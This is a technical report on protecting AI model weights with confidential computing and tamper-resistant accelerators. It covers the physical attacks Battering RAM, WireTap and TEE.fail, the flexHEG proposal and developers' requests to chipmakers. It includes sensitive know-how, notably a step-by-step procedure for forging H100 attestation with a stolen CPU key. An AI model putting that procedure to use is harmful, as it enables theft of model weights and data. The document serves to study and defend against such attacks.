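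Counting flaws is a poor way to compare manufacturers. Intel (2026) claims that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported 77 percent more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did. Intel is AMD's main competitor, and the count depends partly on how hard people looked for flaws. AMD published part of its security firmware's source code in 2023, and an outside researcher then found several flaws in it. Nvidia's GPU firmware is still closed, so a short list of published GPU flaws would be weak evidence that an H100 is safer than the CPU beside it.

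## Physical attacks that confidential computing does not claim to stop

Intel, AMD and Nvidia publicly state that their confidential computing does not protect against most physical attacks. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers disclosed three such attacks, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. None of them compromised a GPU, but one let unprotected workloads pass Nvidia's attestation.

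### What the vendors exclude

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021, four years before the attacks, compares the original SGX with the version for large servers. Both versions are designed to keep out hostile software. But if someone tampers with the memory hardware, the server version does not detect altered data or old data put back in place of new. It also keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once and cannot watch it change.

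AMD's exclusion is broader. Its security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Nvidia tries to stop people from tapping some of the connections outside its GPUs. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe PCIe link encryption as a safeguard against physical attacks on the link. However, Nvidia excludes attackers who open the GPU's package. Its confidential mode depends on a CPU with its own TEE, so a developer who rents an H100 also accepts the CPU maker's exclusions.

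The Confidential Computing Consortium's general threat model covers someone who monitors a bus, so a customer who read only that document would expect more protection than Intel and AMD offer.

### Why the same ciphertext keeps coming back

A CPU's main memory sits in modules that plug into the motherboard, so data has to leave the CPU to reach it. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt the data on the way out using deterministic encryption, which means the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

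Suppose a program writes four numbers to one address while someone records the bus. The ciphertexts in this table are invented and shortened.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that also uses a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9C41 | 9C41 |
| 2 | 7 | 2BE8 | 5D07 |
| 3 | 0 | 9C41 | E13A |
| 4 | 7 | 2BE8 | 8F66 |

In the third column, the observer can see that the third write repeats the first. If the observer knows that the program always starts with zero, then 9C41 means zero at that address from then on. With enough such clues, the observer can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into values without learning the key. A counter that changes on every write, as in the last column, prevents this.

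The dictionary works only when a program writes a small set of values to an address, because a 16-byte block can hold 2¹²⁸ different values. Cryptographic software often does this. Model weights are a harder target, since each block holds eight two-byte weights.

### What Intel gave up to protect more memory

The original SGX, which Intel built for PCs, changed the ciphertext on every write. It also stored a tag with each block to detect changes, and kept the counters in a tree whose top level was inside the CPU. If an attacker put back an old block and its old tag, the CPU detected that the counter no longer matched. Intel's comparison shows that the first SGX defended memory against some physical attacks, contrary to the claim in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) that the threat models of confidential computing have always excluded them.

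The tree took up memory, and reading it used bandwidth. Intel could store more counters on the chip, but the protected memory would grow only in proportion to the number of counters. Adding a level to the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight. Going from 512 megabytes to the 1 terabyte that Intel later supported would have taken four more levels, because that is a 2,048-fold increase and three levels would give only a 512-fold one. Each added level could require another memory read before the CPU could trust the data.

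Johnson and colleagues write that studies had already found slowdowns in programs that used a lot of protected memory. Without the tree, the only slowdown was a small encryption delay on each access. Intel kept the stronger protection on the link between two CPUs, where it encrypts sensitive messages with a counter and checks them for changes and replays. A link is easier to protect because the two ends can count messages, whereas memory needs a stored counter for every block.

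Removing the tree also made aliasing more dangerous. An alias is a second address for the same place in memory, and an attacker can use it to get around the checks on the first. Intel marked each SGX block with a spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory, which catches aliases from outside the protected region. For aliases within the region, Intel relied on firmware that checks for overlaps when the server starts. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that no added hardware could detect those overlaps while the server was running.

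### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Battering RAM creates aliases after startup, so a server that checks for them only at startup cannot detect them. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the CPU and a memory module. Once switched on, it redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The CPU also accepts old data that the attacker puts back, because the encryption does not record when the CPU wrote it.

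According to Intel, Battering RAM let the researchers read and write anywhere in SGX-protected memory. It also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had released software fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, but those fixes did not stop Battering RAM's interposer.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory bus. It used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract an SGX attestation key. Anyone with that key can pass off an unprotected program as one running inside SGX.

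TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to Intel, Chuang and colleagues showed that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and on Xeon 6. Observing one signature was enough to get Intel's signing key. To sign a message, the software computes a table of possible values and uses a secret number to select among them. An attacker who can recognise the encrypted values can see which ones were selected, work out the secret number, and from that get the signing key.

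| Attack | TEEs affected | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

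TEE.fail used a device on the memory bus to extract keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, on an AMD Zen 5 server. The attack worked even though ciphertext hiding was on and OpenSSL's code guards against timing attacks.

The researchers also showed that protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. They extracted a private key directly from an application's SGX enclave on the Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to get the master key that all the network's validators share. An attacker with access to a server that holds a model could similarly target the key that decrypts the weights directly.

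Equipment for recording traffic on the memory bus has recently become much cheaper to build. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described an attack that recorded the unencrypted addresses a CPU requested to learn which data a program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment. They built theirs for less than 1 percent of that price, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

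Besides the equipment, TEE.fail required control of the server's operating system, because the researchers could observe only one memory channel at a time and had to steer the right data to it. A dishonest cloud operator would already have that control. The equipment would fit the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, but an amateur would probably need someone else to turn the method into a kit. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers published the interposer's schematics, which makes such a kit easier to produce.

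### How the vendors responded

Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope and decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. As extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, it recommended a memory-integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeon chips and on Xeon 6 chips with performance cores. That mode checks for altered data, so it would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which do not alter data on the bus.

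AMD said it did not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail. According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail in a real attack.

The vendors consistently refuse to treat these attacks as ordinary flaws because they had already excluded them from their threat models, but the attacks still defeat the attestation that customers rely on.

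### How a stolen CPU key defeats GPU attestation

To pass attestation for an H100, an attacker using TEE.fail forges the CPU's report and borrows a GPU's:

1. The attacker extracts the certification key from a genuine, fully updated Intel server. It can be any such server, including one the attacker bought.
2. The attacker uses this key to certify a signing key of their own. They can now sign an Intel report for any machine, listing whatever software the customer has approved.
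3. They run the customer's program on a machine with no TEE.
4. When the verifier asks for the GPU's report, they pass the request to a genuine Nvidia GPU in another computer. That GPU signs a fresh report, so the verifier's random number does not expose the trick.
5. The verifier finds both reports valid, and the customer sends its data or keys to the unprotected program.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers under TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a language model. They did not steal any weights, but a key server that relied on the same two reports would release the key to decrypt them.

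*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the attack succeeds because Nvidia does not tie the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. Doing so would not be enough to stop the attack while an attacker can forge the CPU's report.

### Memory inside the package

An H100's HBM is harder to tap than a CPU's memory, because it is inside the package and has no socket where someone could insert an interposer. The Graviton paper and Gu et al. both describe such a tap as very difficult, but these are expert judgements, not test results.

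An attacker who did succeed would gain more than one who tapped a CPU's memory bus, because the H100's HBM holds plaintext. Nvidia engineers wrote in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, that the GPU secures its protected region in a way that lets it process data at full speed. Nvidia therefore faced a trade-off similar to Intel's between speed and security, but it could rely on the chip package for physical protection.

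This argument does not apply to every GPU with a confidential mode. The RTX PRO 6000, which Google rents out as a confidential service, has its memory chips on the circuit board outside the GPU's package, where connections are easier to reach. Eight linked H100s are also exposed outside their packages, because they exchange data in plaintext.

Some physical attacks don't require opening the package. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock at a chosen moment so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a signature check. Nvidia lists defences against this in its recent GPU generations, but the list doesn't show how well they work. An attacker can also try to infer secrets from the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

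There is little public evidence about fault injection against data-center accelerators or about their emissions. This is not very reassuring, because CPUs are a cheaper target for researchers and attacking them is a way around the GPU.

### Whether guarded data centers are enough

Vendors and cloud companies can reasonably reply that nobody can install an interposer without entering the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about TEE.fail, says it is a meaningful protection that a random attacker cannot walk into a large cloud company's data center and open a server. For a developer worried about ordinary criminals, guards and locks may be enough to stop direct attacks on its own servers.

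An attacker can extract a key from a server at home and use it to forge a report that appears to come from a machine in a guarded building. The guards help only if the developer's key server accepts only a short list of known machines instead of any genuine chip. Intel suggests that operators show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) propose related ways to connect a TEE to an organisation or a data center.

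KU Leuven lists maintenance staff among the people who could carry out Battering RAM, an attack it says leaves no trace. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, so a technician with a plausible reason to open a server might manage it during a repair. Cameras and a rule that staff work in pairs would add more risk for someone acting alone than for two people who cooperate.

An attacker could also install an interposer at the assembly plant or while the server is in transit to the data center. Attestation would probably not reveal it, because the CPU's report covers firmware and software, not the wiring of the memory modules. The operator would have to inspect the hardware on arrival.

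States are the hardest attackers to defend against because they can recruit insiders, intercept shipments and spend far more than $1,000. A government might also compel the cloud company to cooperate, in which case the company's guards would no longer protect the hardware from that government. RAND's conditions for SL4 require a TEE with protections against physical attack, but Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threat models of their CPU TEEs. Guarded buildings can reduce the risk from states, but they don't make the CPU more resistant to physical attack.

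### Which fixes need new chips

Making ciphertext change on every write would require a new chip, because CPU makers would have to replace the memory encryption engine. Researchers proposed in 2026 to store a fresh random number for each block in the spare space of error-correcting memory, and estimated a slowdown of about 2 percent, including integrity checks. This would make repeated values hard to recognise, but it would not by itself stop an attacker from putting back an old block together with its old number. The original SGX detected such replays by keeping the top of its counter tree inside the CPU.

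Neither Intel nor AMD announced a new encryption engine in its response to the attacks. A year later, *TEE Anchor* still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because Intel had dropped the PC version of SGX, which resisted such attacks. If a CPU maker decided in January 2027 to build a new engine, and the work took as long as estimated earlier for accelerators, the first chips would enter use between April 2029 and August 2031.

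| Fix | New silicon needed? | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Different ciphertext on every write | Yes, in the CPU | Recognising repeated values, as in WireTap and TEE.fail |
| Memory-integrity mode | No, on some recent Xeon chips | Some aliasing attacks, such as Battering RAM |
| Disguising secrets in software | No | Recognition of the secrets that programmers disguise |
| Accepting only known machines | No | Forged reports from machines elsewhere |
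| Sending the weights' key only to the accelerator | Depends on the accelerator | Theft of weights through the CPU |

The researchers behind TEE.fail recommend software countermeasures in the meantime, but these are likely to be expensive.

The last fix in the table is the most useful for weights because it relies less on the CPU's encryption. In a design like Ascend-CC, the CPU handles only ciphertext, so an attacker who forged the CPU's report would not get the weights. An accelerator maker could build this without waiting for Intel or AMD, but the accelerator's package and identity key would then have to withstand physical attack on their own.

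## What a tamper-resistant accelerator would require

Some devices already protect secrets from people who have physical access to them. Banks store their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that erase the keys if someone tries to break in. Payment terminals protect the keys that encrypt customers' PINs in much the same way. IBM's 4758, an HSM that could run a customer's own programs inside its enclosure, went on sale in 1998, according to Unmitigated Risk. An accelerator maker can borrow these methods, but an accelerator gives off far more heat than an HSM and holds far more data to erase.

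### How existing devices detect an intrusion

The simplest HSMs rely on physical barriers. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small model whose working parts sit under epoxy, inside a case with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. More secure devices detect intrusion, many of them with a mesh of fine conductive wires in the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and erases the keys if drilling or cutting changes it.

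*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists other sensors that can trigger the same response, including ones for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a key without a battery. The device measures tiny manufacturing differences, for example in the mesh itself, and derives the key from them each time it starts. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer derive the key. However, deriving a key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in closer to a millisecond. The key also passes through ordinary circuits during use, where an attacker might read it.

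Radio could protect a whole server without a mesh. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a transmitter and receiver inside the case record how radio waves travel within it, and a large change raises an alarm. This design relies on attackers being unable to predict how their tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might build a copy or simulation of the server to practise on. Petrie and Aarne also point out that tests of the original prototype used only metal probes.

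Buyers usually compare HSMs using FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic devices. atsec (2019), a security testing company, summarises its physical requirements:

| FIPS level | Enclosure | Abnormal voltage and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None listed |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None listed |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; detection and response on covers and doors; protection against direct probing | Built-in protection, or testing |
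| 4 | Detection and response around the whole device | Built-in protection, plus defences against fault injection |

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a Level 3 device must erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering, and Level 4 extends detection to the entire enclosure. A thief who drills through a side wall to avoid the cover should therefore trigger a Level 4 device's tamper response. These levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

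Very few products reach Level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers once extracted a key from an IBM 4758 through a software flaw, without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best enclosures, although nobody outside government knows what it would cost them per device.

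### Heat and data have to cross the wall

A hardware security module (HSM) card that takes all its power from a PCIe slot produces at most 75 watts of heat, so its maker can seal it in resin. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200, which produces up to 1,200 watts, would overheat under the same coating.

Designers can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or they can enclose the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering air holes with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. A rack of 72 GPUs at 1,200 watts each would have to shed 86 kilowatts this way, not counting the heat from its CPUs and switches.

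Data also has to cross the wall, and it needs encryption if an attacker can reach the wires outside. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computation this requires by assuming about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so encrypting B bytes per second uses roughly 75B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) of its capacity.

| H100 connection | Data rate | Share of capacity needed for encryption |
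|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits could do the same work more efficiently, so the table is most useful for comparing where to put the tamper-resistant enclosure. An enclosure around the package keeps HBM traffic inside, so only NVLink and PCIe traffic needs encryption, and Blackwell already encrypts both. With an enclosure around a whole server, NVLink traffic between its GPUs could also stay unencrypted.

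Electrical power also comes from outside, so the chip needs its own defences against fault injection through the supply voltage.

### Erasing a model in time

An HSM can protect everything it holds by erasing one key, which may be only 32 bytes long. The H100s in Azure's confidential service each have 94 gigabytes of HBM, which holds the weights in plaintext. Overwriting all of it at 3 terabytes per second would take about 30 milliseconds, much longer than a good sensor takes to respond. The memory controller would have to keep working during that time, even though the attacker may have just damaged it or cut the power. Memory also keeps its contents for a while after losing power, and for longer if the attacker has chilled it.

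Encrypting the HBM and erasing only the key would be faster. This method requires an encryption engine in the accelerator, so a company that adds an enclosure to an existing H100 cannot use it. The compute cores would still hold some plaintext, which is why Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard calls for tamper protection around both the cores and the memory.

An H100 keeps its identity key in fuses, which hold their contents without power. An attacker who opened the package after the weights were gone might still read the key and use it to impersonate the GPU. Designers could avoid this by making the chip's identity also depend on a second secret, stored in memory that the tamper circuit can erase.

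### Repairs and false alarms

Data-center technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, but a sealed enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. Keeping it sealed gets harder as it holds more accelerators. Suppose each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year. With eight in an enclosure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. With 72, it is 98 percent.

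The operator could install spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between other chips.

False alarms also add up across a large cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a frontier model. If 100,000 accelerators were enclosed individually, and each enclosure raised a false alarm once a century on average, the operator would face about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. The operator could inspect and reload the machine if an alarm only erased keys, but would lose 1 percent of the accelerators every year if each alarm permanently disabled a chip.

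Sensitive tamper sensors are more likely to cause false alarms in an accelerator than in a hardware security module. For example, a sensor that detects rapid cooling, meant to catch an attacker freezing the memory, may also trigger when a heavy workload suddenly stops.

### Package, rack or room

The protective boundary can enclose one chip, a server or rack, or a whole room. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that the US government help build highly secure AI data centers, which would protect accelerators at the room scale. It estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. No comparable estimates exist for the smaller enclosures, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might typically accept a 1 to 2 percent increase in the cost of a data center, or 5 percent if regulators required it.

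| Boundary | Attackers it could exclude | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | People with access to the server but without tools for working on the chip itself | No public estimate | 1–4 years to reach all leading designs, then fleet replacement |
| Server or rack | Technicians and thieves with ordinary tools | No public estimate | 1–3 years for an enclosure that shows tampering; longer for one that reacts |
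| Whole room | Outsiders, but not staff with permission to enter | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | No public estimate; feasibility study and pilots first |

The lead times for the package and the rack come from Petrie and Aarne, who call the longer one a rough estimate. A package-level boundary forces an attacker to use specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can alter individual circuits on a chip, but the boundary has to be part of the product from the start. A rack enclosure could go around accelerators that a developer already owns, though an attacker who gets through it reaches all of them at once.

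A guarded room is the only one of the three that requires no new hardware. But TEE.fail showed that someone can still extract a key from a machine elsewhere and forge a report. A developer worried about attacks by states would probably want all three, because a locked room and a sealed rack make it harder to bring an ion beam near a chip.

### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed public plan for a tamper-resistant accelerator, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), comes from research on arms control for AI. It is meant to let a developer prove what it is doing with its accelerators, for example to the other members of a treaty, without revealing its models. An early memo appeared on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024), and ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part report.

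*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing the accelerator, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside one enclosure. The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips and can also permanently disable the accelerator. That circuit has no connection that would let anyone trigger it remotely.

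Petrie and Aarne favour a design they call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the only route for data into and out of the accelerator. The processor can encrypt everything that leaves, and it doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own reports of what it sends.

Nvidia would have to help put an interlock inside its chips, but another company might be able to build one into the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Current NICs carry up to 100 gigabytes per second and already contain encryption circuits and programmable processors. Operators can also replace them. Petrie and Aarne report, for example, that Amazon is fitting its own NICs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

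NVLink traffic stays inside the server or rack and does not pass through the NIC. To check what an accelerator is computing, the NIC would have to read the accelerator's HBM over PCIe, and a skilled attacker might feed it false data. Nvidia's confidential mode also blocks such reads by other companies' devices. A developer that wanted both the NIC's checks and confidential mode would need Nvidia to change that mode, and would then have to trust the NIC with its weights.

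### The roadmap

Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects for an outside group with $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to assess existing chips; 10–40 to design a new block |
| Accurate record of each computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks against the rules | 4 for basic checks; 10 or more for advanced ones |

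The total ranges from 42 person-years, with only basic checks, to at least 92. The enclosure and the processor, which matter most for protecting weights, account for 14 to 54 of those person-years.

Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if the results are easy to add to existing machines. Counting from their report, that is April 2027 to April 2029. They aimed for 2027 so that the system could go into the large data centers planned for the rest of the decade.

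If integration is difficult, accelerator makers will have to build flexHEG into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 1 to 4 years, and that older accelerators would stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years later, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A maker that started in January 2027 would finish the transition between September 2030 and late 2034. The second estimate assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly, and slower growth would keep older accelerators useful for longer.

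The roadmap prioritizes an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering over one that responds to it. Such evidence might be enough for treaty inspectors, because breaking many seals unnoticed would be difficult, but it does little for an owner who finds a broken seal a week after the weights were stolen. Petrie and Aarne leave stronger tamper resistance to industry because they expect companies to develop it to protect model weights.

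### Prototypes and funding

Private donors have paid for much of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists a $4.1 million round, including $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec, a startup developing enclosures for AI hardware. A job advertisement posted by jonathan h claims that the company's product prevents changes to a chip even at nanometre scale, but gives no test results.

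Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered another $2 million to $10 million. It asked for enclosures that fit leading Nvidia GPUs and for teams to attack those enclosures. Longview considers FIPS 140-3 a good starting point but thinks securing accelerators will take new research. It doubts any enclosure can stop a state that does not mind being caught, and hopes instead to deter attackers who want to avoid detection.

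An accelerator could respond to tampering by destroying its own chip. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes tests that physically destroyed the Nvidia P100, an older data-center GPU, though some arrangements left the chip intact and the researcher had not yet connected the device to advanced tamper sensors. An operator would also need permits, safety training and approval to ship the finished product. Petrie and Aarne list less drastic options, such as capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip. These could work with existing accelerators.

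Government research funding has not been specific to accelerators. ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million in a programme that includes physical ways of establishing trust between AI agents, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists tamper-evident materials among the subjects of a related ARIA call. The researcher davidad, who supports flexHEG and has helped define its requirements, divides the question of its feasibility into six problems and says that not all of them are completely solved.

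### Anti-tamper technology held by governments

Some of the missing technology may already exist. IFP says the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of government projects with more advanced defences than any commercial product. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a chipmaker would need a research breakthrough or could license existing technology.

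IFP proposes that agencies license or release the relevant technology, pay companies to adapt it, and set up laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware. It gives no schedule. A chipmaker building a government method into its package would need the details before finishing the chip's architecture, so any delay in releasing them would add to the lead time.

The government has a reason to refuse, because Nvidia sells its accelerators around the world and a rival state could buy some and take them apart to study the defence. HSM makers face a similar risk and publish little about how their enclosures work. A developer that only wants to protect its weights could accept a secret design, as banks do with HSMs. Secrecy would not work for the flexHEG plan, because countries that distrust each other would need to inspect the design for hidden controls.

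Government-owned data centers might avoid some of this conflict, because agencies could use sensitive technology there without selling it. IFP suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them from scratch. These facilities could protect a finished model, but not its weights during earlier training on ordinary commercial accelerators.

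## What AI developers have asked chipmakers for, and whether it changed their plans

AI developers have publicly asked for better-protected accelerators since May 2024. Nvidia had announced most of the matching features before the requests appeared, so the requests could not have caused them. Developers may have had more influence in private or on chips still in design, but there is little public evidence either way.

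### OpenAI's request of May 2024

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) appeared on 3 May of that year and proposed six security measures. The first concerned accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs to have three properties:

- Each GPU can prove cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
- Model weights stay encrypted until the server loads them onto the GPU.
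- Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so a developer can encrypt weights for a chosen GPU or group of GPUs. Users could encrypt their requests for those GPUs too.

OpenAI argued that weights are harder to protect than most other valuable digital secrets because they have to be online to be useful. The owner of a cryptocurrency key can keep it offline, but a developer has to put its weights on servers that customers can reach, and on research machines while it trains new models.

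The post was more of an appeal for investment than an order. It did not name a chipmaker, set a deadline or give a technical specification. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* mentions a $1 million grant programme for outside researchers.

OpenAI acknowledged that early versions of confidential computing for GPUs were just reaching the market. Nvidia's H100 already met the first request, but it met the second only if OpenAI trusted the confidential virtual machine that decrypts the weights on the CPU. Nvidia has not documented a way to encrypt weights so that only a particular GPU can read them, which would avoid decrypting them on the CPU.

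### Two different requests in 2025

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper came out on 18 June 2025, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). It sets requirements for three parts of a system that runs a model:

- **The loader**, the program that decrypts and runs the model inside the TEE, must work with any model and contain no secrets, because someone could reverse-engineer it. It must do nothing with the weights beyond what running the model requires.
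- **The accelerator**, if it has its own TEE, must decrypt the weights itself and keep the plaintext in its private memory. It must encrypt results before they leave, switch off debugging and performance measurement, and attest to its state.
- **Attestation** must come before the release of any key. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper interprets RAND's conditions as effectively requiring the key server to run inside the TEE.

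Current hardware makes the last requirement difficult to meet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some TEEs based on virtual machines lack both permanent storage and a confidential source of random numbers that gives the same values after a restart. A key server running in such a TEE would lose its keys whenever it stopped.

The paper gives advice to people who build these systems and contains no direct requests to chipmakers. It cites the H100 as an example of an accelerator with a TEE. It does not cover training or the security of links between accelerators, although a frontier developer needs both.

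Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, addressed the hardware industry at a 2025 conference in Santa Clara. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes him as saying that safety "has to be built into the hardware", because today's safety software assumes that the hardware is secure. OpenAI's requests included kill switches for AI clusters, telemetry to detect abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators.

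Ho was worried about models misbehaving, while the earlier requests were about theft. These aims can conflict, because Ho wants hardware that the operator can monitor constantly, but the H100's confidential mode turns off performance counters because an attacker can learn from them. To satisfy both, a chipmaker would have to get telemetry to the developer without letting the host read it.

In an argument closer to the 2024 request, Anthropic's Jason Clinton has said that developers need TEEs and hardware-based assurances to run advanced models safely in many kinds of data center, Converge Digest reports.

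### The accelerator clauses of the SL5 Standard

The most specific public request is version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026. The draft adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues thank Clinton and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

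The accelerator clauses apply to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of a developer's network where machines can read the weights. The last column of this table combines the draft's assessment of Blackwell with Nvidia's documentation.

| Feature | What the accelerator must do | Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Store keys where the host cannot reach them; prove its identity and firmware remotely | Has an identity key and signs reports |
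| Memory isolation | Block the host from sensitive memory under rules the accelerator controls | Relies on a TEE in the CPU |
| Encrypted interconnects | Encrypt everything sent to other accelerators and detect changes | Encrypts NVLink for up to eight B200s or B300s |
| Checks on executed code | Run only signed code, and stop approved operations from being combined to leak data | Relies on a TEE in the CPU; no check on combinations |
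| Tamper protection | Protect every part that holds plaintext | Threat model excludes attacks that open the package |

The memory clause requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access before it decrypts anything, and to finish encrypting the results before it restores access. Huawei's Ascend-CC prototype works this way.

Another clause requires accelerators to authenticate each other without relying on the host. Blackwell may not meet this requirement, because software on the host sets up the groups of GPUs.

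The code clause covers both firmware and the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. A hostile host could combine approved programs to leak weights, so the draft suggests either checking the order in which they run, as Ascend-CC does, or allowing only a few large programs that engineers have checked.

Developers would also lose some flexibility, because the draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. A researcher could not try out a new routine there until someone had tested and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their methods for controlling code would be practical for training or for research into how models work internally. A developer's researchers might therefore oppose a feature that its security team wants.

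Under the acquisition clause, buyers must write all these features into their contracts as functional requirements during the architecture and design phases, before tape-out. The contract should also let the buyer test a sample before accepting delivery, to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Those tests could give a buyer grounds to reject a shipment, but they would come too late to fix the logic. The draft also does not explain how a buyer can persuade a chipmaker to sign such a contract. The standard is voluntary, so a developer that cannot get the terms it wants can still buy the chips.

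### Comparing the dates

Nvidia (2024) announced Blackwell on 18 March 2024, 46 days before OpenAI's post, and promised support for new protocols that encrypt the chip's connections. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Powerful Blackwell GPU Architecture For Next-Gen AI Workloads At GTC* lists TEE-I/O, which lets a CPU's TEE include attached devices such as GPUs. An Nvidia product page also lists protection of data on NVLink.

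Nvidia must have decided on these features much earlier. Rubin took at least ten months from tape-out to first shipments. If Blackwell took as long to reach its first cloud preview in November 2024, it taped out by about January 2024. If logic design took 18 months or more before that, as it did at the older pace, it began by about July 2022.

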